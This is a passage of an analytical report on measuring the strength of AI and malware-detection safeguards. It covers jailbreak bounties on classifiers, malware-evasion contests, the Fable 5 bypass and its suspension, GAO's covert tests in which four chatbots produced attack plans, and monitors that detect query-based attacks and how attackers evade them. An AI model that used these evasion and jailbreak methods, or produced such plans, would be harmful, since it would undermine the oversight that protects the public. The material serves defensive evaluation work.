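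The choice of requests creates a similar problem. StrongREJECT includes only requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easier to score and safer to publish, but it leaves out the difficult, extended help that might matter most to an attacker. Success on these requests also doesn't show that the attacker learned anything hard to find elsewhere. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a smaller set of 41 requests on which judges were right 70% of the time on average. Testers who use it will make fewer scoring mistakes but miss jailbreaks that work only on the requests it omits.

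### Requests whose harm is in dispute

Malware researchers have doubtful cases as well as clear ones, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Pierazzi and colleagues labeled apps using reports from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They treated an app as benign if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They discarded apps with one to three flags as "grayware".

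Collections of harmful requests contain many more disputed cases. Souly and colleagues found that one included a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. For their own collection, they chose six categories of request that every company policy they checked prohibited. But policies change, and they noted that OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses.

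Dual-use requests are even harder to judge, because the same correct answer can help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. A judge that sees only the text often can't tell who is asking. *ATTCK-R* reports that even experts disagree about the boundary between mild and severe violations, so it uses a yes-or-no verdict instead. Two testers who draw the line in different places can therefore get different success rates from identical answers, even if neither makes a mistake.

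Testers could discard doubtful requests, as malware researchers discard grayware. This would make their results easier to compare, but it would also remove some of the most realistic attacks because, as Anthropic noted when it revised its biology safeguards, sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

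## Contests and expert testing

An attack success rate leaves out how hard the attacker had to work. Contests and expert tests can measure that effort, because skilled people choose their own methods and the testers record how many hours or queries an attack takes. A safeguard that eventually fails may still be useful if most attackers give up or get caught before they succeed.

### Malware contests

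The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition ran every year from 2019 to 2022. In the first contest, entrants had to alter 50 malicious Windows programs to evade three detectors. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, entrants had white-box access, and the altered programs had to keep working. A program earned one point for each detector it evaded, for a maximum total of 150. In MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, an organizer recalls that about 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one detector. Two entrants reached 150 points within hours of each other.

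In 2020 the organizers invited entrants to submit detectors too. A detector qualified if it caught at least 90% of malware, flagged at most 1% of benign files and answered within five seconds. Attackers now saw only yes-or-no verdicts, although the organizers published how their own sample detector worked. About 60 people registered, but only two submitted a valid detector and only five evaded a detector, according to *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) by CUJO AI, a security company that helped run the contest.

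*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning detector, which combined several models with checks for common tricks and a memory of files it had already blocked. Of all the working altered files that entrants submitted, 23% evaded it, compared with 58% for the other entry and 94% for the organizers' sample detector. But one team got all 50 programs past all three detectors, so the winner's 23% mostly reflects the weaker entrants. One of them succeeded with 18% of the files and another with none.

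The team that beat every detector had also built the one that came second. Ceschin and Botacin (2021) explain in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition* that their first methods fully defeated only the organizers' sample detector. They next targeted their own detector because they knew it best. Before the contest, they had tested it on 594 altered files left over from 2019, and it caught 88.9% of them, which their research group, SECRET (2020), considered a good result. Contestants then evaded it 165 times.

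Ceschin and Botacin needed 741 queries for their 150 evasions, or about five each. They note that five attempts might not be enough to set off a typical intrusion detector. However, the number of queries is a poor measure of their effort, because they had already tried their files on copies of earlier detectors and in their own sandbox, and they had a year's experience from the first contest. The rules also broke ties in favour of the entrant with fewer queries, and the organizers noticed that entrants became more cautious about submitting files.

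A programming error in the 2020 contest showed why contests need to check that attacks work. For the last five days, the scoring system accepted every altered file as working, even if it crashed. The organizers had already chosen the wrong winner when they discovered the error.

More than 120 people registered in 2021, and six detectors qualified. Nobody achieved a perfect score, though a new rule had banned part of the method that won in 2020. The table lists the four highest scores from Ceschin and Botacin's account.

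| Entrant | Evasions, out of 300 | Queries | Queries per evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceschin and Botacin | 196 | 600 | 3 |
| Second | 167 | 3,004 | 18 |
| Third | 114 | 55,701 | 489 |
| Fourth | 113 | 3,772 | 33 |

The third entrant used more than 90 times as many queries as the winners but achieved much less. A defender who knows only that a detector withstood tens of thousands of queries therefore knows little about how it would fare against the winners.

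The organizers' summary of the same contest, CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), could also mislead. It reports that the best detectors failed on less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. But the leading entrants each got 25 to 32 of the 50 programs past all six detectors, so even the best detector failed on at least 64% of the programs against the most successful entrant. The prompt-injection contest run by Nasr and colleagues had a similar gap between success rates per submission and per challenge.

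Quiring and colleagues concluded from the contests that their detector needed to monitor programs as they run, because static features reveal little about encrypted content. MRG Effitas found that ordinary antivirus signatures still caught many of the files that had fooled the learned detectors, so it recommended combining the two methods, though it expected more false alarms as a result. False alarms were already a problem. SECRET reports that the 2020 detectors flagged most of the harmless files in the Windows system folder, even though they had met the 1% limit on false alarms on the organizers' test files.

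Defenders can also repair a weakness once a contest exposes it. In 2021 the organizers added a track for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. Four entrants evaded every phishing detector within the six weeks allowed, according to Microsoft (2021), the sponsor. The next year the organizers trained some of the detectors on each page as a browser would build it, and the earlier attacks stopped working, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022).

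### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known contests for AI safeguards tested a system that Anthropic published in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained harm classifiers from written rules instead of collecting examples by hand:

1. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
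2. A language model without refusal training writes requests of each kind, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software varies these texts by translating them, rewording them and putting them into the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents further attacks.
4. The developers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, and add harmless material so that the classifiers don't flag too much.

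The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one estimate crosses the threshold. The developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new training data.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders a bounty for finding weaknesses. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants knew the system's general design and tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report covered. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail as an unprotected model's answer.

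None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but none succeeded on more than five under the stricter standard of matching the unprotected model's detail. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was barely harmful or by getting very long answers that happened to include many of the expected details. The classifiers may therefore have been stronger than the scores suggest. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this jailbreak against the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used it.

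The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version aimed at chemical weapons and tested it automatically with thousands of stored jailbreak attempts. These succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. Some of the stored attempts were designed to get past classifiers, but they didn't change in response to the ones being tested, so the 4.4% is an estimate of F_fixed, the failure rate on stored attacks. The bounty result came from the prototype and the small rise in refusals from the later version, so neither test showed that one system had both strengths.

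For a week in February 2025, a separate public demonstration let anyone attack a system guarding eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic reports that four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, so a five-day demonstration would have made the defence look completely successful. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four $55,000 in total.

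The bounty had taken an estimated 4,720 hours. Sharma and colleagues give a range of 3,242 to 7,417 and usually say "over 3,000". They calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports, which may make it too high. But even a reliable total says less than it seems to. Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in H hours is then

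e^(−λH).

This chance falls below 5% only when λH is greater than about 3. A test that finds no universal jailbreak therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about 3/H. For 4,720 hours of testing, that limit is about one every 1,600 hours.

The demonstration's rate was lower than that, at one in 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been as easy to break, the bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing. The two results are therefore compatible and don't show which system was stronger.

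### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for the successor system by how often participants found serious weaknesses. They called an attack high-risk if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

| System | Queries | High-risk attacks | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
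| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Four of the attacks on the first system got it to answer all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack got all eight answers from the system with the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage system.

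The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the system with the probe were no stronger than the other two-stage system, 198,000 queries would produce between one and two high-risk attacks on average, and one or none almost half the time. There is better evidence that both two-stage systems improved on the original design, though it is not conclusive for the newer one alone.

For the two-stage systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the contest's eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. These changes could make universal jailbreaks easier to find but could also discourage people from reporting the partial successes that still count as high-risk. A lower rate of reports therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifier is stronger.

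Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system with the probe, but the person who found its one high-risk weakness reported spending 30. The total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it is more useful for judging an average participant's chances, while the 30 hours are a better guide to what a talented attacker might need.

Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries. A contest in which no one succeeds can therefore show that a system resists the people who entered without showing that it resists the best attackers.

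### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI has its own experts attack companies' systems. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The prohibited information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get harmful biological answers from one model, and more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later.

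AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold difference, but the two times measure somewhat different work. The expert broke the first model by finding and applying an already public weakness, but needed a new jailbreak for the second. The comparison shows that the second developer had closed off the easy route, which is real progress. It doesn't show how long the first model would have withstood someone who had never heard of the public weakness, or how quickly someone who already had the new jailbreak could break the second.

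The seven-hour figure also doesn't represent the whole industry. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. A model that was hard to jailbreak for biological misuse was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. In data from a public contest, general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so companies can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models do.

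### From hours to a safety claim

The number of hours testers spend attacking a system is useful for a decision only alongside some account of who might attack it and what they would do. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published principles that divide the evaluation of safeguards into five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, and gathers evidence that they are sufficient. The developer then plans how to keep checking them after release, and argues that the evidence and the plan together justify going ahead.

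The Institute's example safety case, from the same year, sets out such an argument for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, red-teamers attack the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then uses that estimate to model how much the extra effort would discourage misuse. It repeats the process while the system is in use, updating its risk estimate when new jailbreaks appear.

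Some invented numbers show the main idea. Suppose N people a year want dangerous help from a chatbot, and q(h) is the share of them who are willing and able to spend h hours getting it. The expected number who succeed is then

N · q(h).

If N is 200 and 5% would persist for 100 hours, 10 people would get past a safeguard that takes 100 hours to evade. The company can then ask whether those 10 could do serious harm with the answers, and whether it would catch some of them before they did.

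Contests help to estimate h, but not N or q. People who enter a contest for money may give up much sooner than someone planning an attack, and they may also be far more skilled. A safeguard could therefore demand more effort from novices than the contest suggests. But a well-funded group might hire better attackers than the contest attracted.

Rewards affect a contest's results, even with the same participants. In the 2025 bounty, participants could collect a reward once their answers reached half of the expected detail, so they had little reason to keep improving an attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

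Access can also bias the estimate the other way, making safeguards look weaker than they would be in normal use. Participants in the public demonstration could ask an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, but in normal use it could repair weaknesses as it found them and investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

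Sharma and colleagues offer another way to connect test results with harm. They treat a weapon as the product of N steps, and assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer for each step 60% of the time and partial information otherwise. If only detailed answers were useful, the chance of getting all of them would be 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They present this calculation as an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that success on one step doesn't make success on the next more likely. A universal jailbreak does make it more likely, so the calculation is least reliable for the attacks that matter most.

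### After the first break

All these calculations change if attackers share what they learn. Suppose a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and one hour to apply. If n people use it, the average effort is

100/n + 1 hours.

If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and one hour to use once published, the average time per attacker is 101 hours for a single attacker and two hours when 100 attackers share it. Suppose that 10 of 200 would-be attackers would get through without a published jailbreak, and that 80% would spend an hour using one. Publishing the jailbreak raises the number who get through from 10 to 160, even though the model hasn't changed and the 100-hour measurement was correct.

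Companies therefore have reason to look for jailbreaks that other people have already found. Since 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports from people who come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives a rough measure of how many old jailbreaks still work on new models. 0DIN, a company that runs bounties for AI weaknesses, tried its collection of known jailbreaks on new Claude models and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

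The decline suggests that Anthropic had become better at blocking known attacks. But 0DIN's test ended early when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum. The test was also fixed, and a count of working jailbreaks doesn't measure how much dangerous help each one provides. The time it took to discover one of the 11 doesn't matter to someone who already has it.

The suspension followed a widely publicized jailbreak in June 2026, and the dispute over such claims shows why a report of a jailbreak should say more than whether the safeguards were broken. Kovacs, in the security news site SecurityWeek, describes Anthropic's reply to a researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5. The company said that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion,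 so its reply doesn't settle the matter, and neither does a headline about a jailbreak.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has published a draft of the scale for cybersecurity and opened a bounty programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities and how many different tasks it works on. It also gives separate scores for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique (discoverability) and how much work it would take to use. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but gets the full score once it is public.

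## Detectors and AI safeguards in use

When a detector or safeguard fails in ordinary use, the case proves that the weakness was real and shows how the people responsible reacted. It can't show how often such failures occur. If attackers make N attempts, a share p of the attempts succeed, and a share r of the successes become public, the expected number of public cases is

N · p · r.

Outsiders usually can't work out how often attempts succeed from a count of public cases, because they seldom know how many attempts were made or what share of successes became public. Ten public cases could come from 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate if every success became public, or from 10,000 attempts with a 10% success rate if only one success in a hundred did.

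### An antivirus product and a computer game

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (Skylight Cyber, July 2019) describes a way around the learned detector in Cylance's antivirus product. Researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, took apart the installed software, which gave them something close to white-box access, and found that the detector strongly favoured files resembling a certain computer game. When they added text from the game to a malicious file, the file's score moved into the safe range and the malware still worked. The same text succeeded with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, much as a universal jailbreak works for many requests.

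The researchers traced the bias to an extra step after the main model, apparently added to stop the product from flagging certain legitimate programs. If they were right, an attempt to reduce false alarms had given attackers a way to evade the product.

Cylance replied within days. It disputed the word "universal", saying that the technique got past one component of the product in certain circumstances, but accepted that the weakness was real. It fixed the version of the detector on its own servers and prepared an update for customers' computers. The company said it had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score.

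The vendor's admission makes this strong evidence that the detector failed. It is weaker evidence about the whole product, since other components might have stopped some of the malware once it ran, and it is no evidence that criminals had used the trick. Testing the repaired version on files padded with the same game's text would be only a fixed test.

### What working attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that criminals often evade detectors with much less effort than Skylight's researchers used. In one case, they examined about a hundred phishing pages that had evaded a security company's detector, which used machine learning to recognize web pages that imitated well-known brands. The people who made the pages had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the look of company names, or put patterns in the background.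 Anyone with a simple image editor could do this without knowing how the detector worked.

These pages are better evidence about real attackers than any laboratory attack, because criminals made them to steal from people. But a blurred logo may come from careless copying, so it doesn't prove that its maker was responding to this or any other detector. The company could also study only the pages it eventually found.

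The strongest attack in the laboratory may therefore not be the one real attackers use most. Suppose that 1,000 phishing pages a month get past a company's detector, 990 with altered logos and ten with changes calculated from the detector's gradient. Training the detector to recognize altered logos might stop most of these pages, whereas making it immune to gradient attacks would still let 990 through. Because the harm from phishing is spread over many small thefts, the company should probably start with the logos. The order could be different for a safeguard against biological weapons, because one skilled attacker could do more harm than hundreds of careless ones.

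Attackers can also adapt without calculating a gradient. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes a June 2026 case in which attackers had AI agents look for new techniques in security research, apply them to malware, test it against different security products, and report the results. This is close to the automated search that Xu and colleagues used against PDF detectors, but it was run by criminals or spies rather than researchers. GAO took the case from industry reports, and its summary gives no figure for how much of the malware evaded detection.

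The same GAO summary includes an attack from February 2026 that fits the phishing evidence better. A low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, but got into devices with passwords that other people had already stolen. The devices had weak passwords and didn't require a second proof of identity, so the attacker didn't need a testing laboratory like the one the attackers built in the other case.

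### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. The US government restricted both three days later.

The restriction was imposed through export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality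 in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

Nearly all public information about the bypass comes from Anthropic and one outside expert to whom it showed the evidence. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company first mentioned the exploit code in a fuller account on 30 June.

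Anthropic then checked whether the bypass had given the researchers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. This kind of check is useful because it distinguishes getting past a safeguard from gaining a dangerous ability. Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

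Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the research paper and considered the bypass minor. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders do this work every day, and that no company can remove this ability without making its model worse at fixing software.

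The details Moussouris gives support her view of the severity. A model may know published flaws from its training data, so finding them again doesn't show that it can discover new ones. The planted flaws are a better test, but their difficulty depends on the people who planted them. Her account is also not fully independent, since Anthropic chose to share the paper with her, and she believed no other outside expert had read it. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris says colleagues who shared her concern hadn't seen the paper, so the letter shows what they thought of the controls but adds little evidence about the bypass.

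The disagreement was partly about what should count as a serious failure. Before the release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. That result provides little evidence about narrow bypasses, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some. The company objected that a general rule of recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

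The government made no technical case that outsiders could check, though it may have known or feared more than it published. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the decision at all.

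### What changed at the return

Mythos 5 came back first, in late June, when the Commerce Department allowed access for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement that appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product will reach people who shouldn't have it. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

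Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. If it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. It said it was setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. These promises seem to have mattered too, since Lutnick wrote, according to DW, that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government.

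Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the company closed the reported gap, which took less than three weeks. But Anthropic built the classifier to stop this technique, so the figure estimates F_fixed, the failure rate on stored attacks, for a single attack. Like the results for Huang and colleagues' retrained malware detector, it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker studied the new version.

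The 99% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted as a case. It would be much stronger evidence that the classifier handles other wordings if the cases included many attempts to get the same help by different routes, rather than close copies of the requests in Amazon's report. Anthropic trained the classifier on a behaviour rather than a fixed phrase, so it may well stop some variations. Anthropic could test this by letting Amazon's researchers try again and counting a success only if Fable 5 completed the security work.

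A blocked user may still be able to get similar help from Opus 4.8, which matched Fable 5 on these tasks in Anthropic's own re-tests. That makes sense if the aim is to withhold only the abilities in which Fable 5 is exceptional. It also means that the 99% measures how often Fable 5 declines work that, by the company's account, was never very dangerous.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Government testers could have found weaknesses that a replay of Amazon's technique would miss. However, this is Anthropic's account of their verdict, and it omits the number of hours, the methods and the success rates that readers would need to compare the two versions.

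As Moussouris had predicted, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. After the return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hamper defenders and waste computing power while the flaws stay in the software. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass reached only the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. If so, the margin worked as intended in June, and Anthropic responded by widening it.

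Other people claimed on social media to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had discovered a universal one. That statement doesn't disprove their claims, but nobody has published a report of them, and no tester who has seen the answers has confirmed them.

### Four covert tests by a government office

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get four chatbots to help plan attacks. The companies didn't know about the tests. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which GAO released to the public on 18 November, covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used services in April. The investigators tested each service once. They randomly assigned two to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They labelled the results A to D without revealing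 which service each letter stood for.

Each of the four services at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, and each service produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. All four suggested a method and specific targets, and three also suggested timing. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

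*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details of the tests that clearly show the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. The investigators began with prepared prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four services. A tester who stopped there would have reported an attack success rate of zero. The investigators then improvised, using each answer to decide what to ask next, and succeeded on all four. They had allowed 24 working hours for each service and needed less than half of that.

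The companies' records look very different from GAO's result. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that representatives of one company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers and a third had been refused, while in others the model had steered the user towards something less harmful. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses in a test that GAO counted as a success for the attacker, and decided that three (0.9%) fell short of its policy.

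Both counts can be right, because an attacker needs only a few useful answers and can combine them with others that look harmless on their own. OpenAI was also applying its own policy, while GAO asked whether a person could probably carry out the plan. A company that monitors its safeguards response by response could therefore judge a conversation safe even though it helped an attacker.

Account enforcement came too late to affect the test. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error had caused this. A suspension may still stop a real attacker from asking more questions, but it can't stop them from using a plan they have already saved.

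Four successes in four tests suggest that success wasn't a rare fluke. If each test had an even chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. But GAO chose the services for their popularity and the scenarios with experts' advice, so the result can't be extended to other subjects. GAO ran only one test per service, and the scenarios may have differed in difficulty, so the result also can't show which company's safeguards were stronger. And it doesn't show how many ordinary users with bad intentions would succeed, because few of them are professional investigators with 24 hours to spend on the attempt.

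How much harm the chatbots added is uncertain too. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the services assembled it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. All four tests used a chatbot, so they don't measure how long the same investigators would have taken with a search engine. For safety, the investigators didn't build a device or attack anything, and they couldn't verify every step. Their check was still far stricter than an automated judge's verdict, because it involved a bomb squad commander and visits to suggested locations.

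ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. That is plausible, given how often they release new versions. Showing how much harder the same task has become would require another covert test, with investigators again free to improvise.

### Holding back new models

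At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to holding back the general release of its most capable new models until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In the same essay, he announced a delay in training the next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The two decisions have different purposes, since a model can be finished and tested while the public has no access to it.

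Anthropic's decision to hold back a product is evidence of how it judges its own filters, and it is more convincing than a statement of concern because it costs money. It doesn't show how often the existing filters fail. It came less than two weeks after GAO's results became public, but the timing alone doesn't show that the results influenced the decision.

Holding back a model protects against attackers who would otherwise reach it through an ordinary account, but it does nothing about models already on sale or those of other companies. Its eventual benefit depends on the test Anthropic uses to decide that its filters are good enough. The filters could block many more stored jailbreaks, or flag fewer harmless requests (as the biology filters did after August), and still fail against an attacker who keeps changing the question.

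## What attackers can observe and how defenders can respond

Someone who wants to get malware past an antivirus product can install a copy on their own computer and test altered files against it for months. The vendor may never learn of the failed attempts. Skylight Cyber's researchers had such a copy when they found the weakness in Cylance's detector. But someone trying to jailbreak a hosted chatbot has to send every attempt through the company's servers, so the company can record and limit the attempts and close the account.

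The difference isn't absolute, since spammers have to test their messages on other people's mail servers, and Cylance also ran a version of its detector on its own servers. Hosting also helps only if the company keeps records and looks at them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people with this access generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the logging along with the blocking, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had therefore lost much of the advantage of hosting, though this isn't evidence that any contractor misused the models.

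### Watching the search for an attack

Most detectors score each input by itself. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tried to catch the attacker's search instead. A black-box attack on an image classifier typically sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users seldom do. Their monitor handles each new picture in three steps:

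1. A neural network converts the picture into 256 numbers, chosen so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers.
2. The monitor finds the 50 most similar pictures in the same user's recent history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the monitor reports an attack and the company closes the account.

The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, arriving in random order, would trigger a report. They then counted how many accounts an attacker would lose before fooling the classifier once. One standard attack needed 14,720 queries and 288 accounts, and another needed 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. Both attacks used about one account for every 51 queries. The monitor can't report an account any sooner, because it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison.

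Chen and colleagues also attacked their own monitor, disguising each picture so that it looked unlike the earlier ones but still revealed something about the classifier. The best version succeeded 76% of the time and used up an average of 97 accounts per success. Against a simpler monitor that compared pixels directly, the same attack needed only 12 accounts, so the learned comparison provided much of the protection.

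*Blacklight* (2020), a paper on a rival monitor, objects that this one detects only a small proportion of an attack's queries because it clears the user's history after each detection. This matters little if the attacker loses an account with each detection and replacing it is expensive, but it matters a great deal if the attacker has plenty of accounts and can continue the same search from the next one.

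In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers could defeat newer monitors of this kind by first working out what the monitor would let through. Chen and colleagues had recognized the risk, since attackers can learn from each closed account which pictures the monitor treats as similar. They suggested delaying the closure so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. By their estimate, a delay that allowed at most 10% more queries would reduce the number of accounts needed for their best attack only from 97 to about 88.

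A looser definition of "similar" would catch more disguised attacks but also flag more customers who upload many photographs of the same thing. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how much such monitors can detect at a given false-positive rate. The trade-off is probably worse for chatbots. Students ask the same question in several ways, and programmers keep resubmitting the same file with small edits, so a run of similar messages is weak evidence of an attack.

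An attacker can also evade query monitors by developing an attack on a different model and sending only the finished version, which leaves no suspicious history. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't obtain the classifier's weights. Their monitor protects only against attackers who need a particular picture misclassified. The classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any mistake would find one after about 13 ordinary pictures.

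### The cost of being flagged

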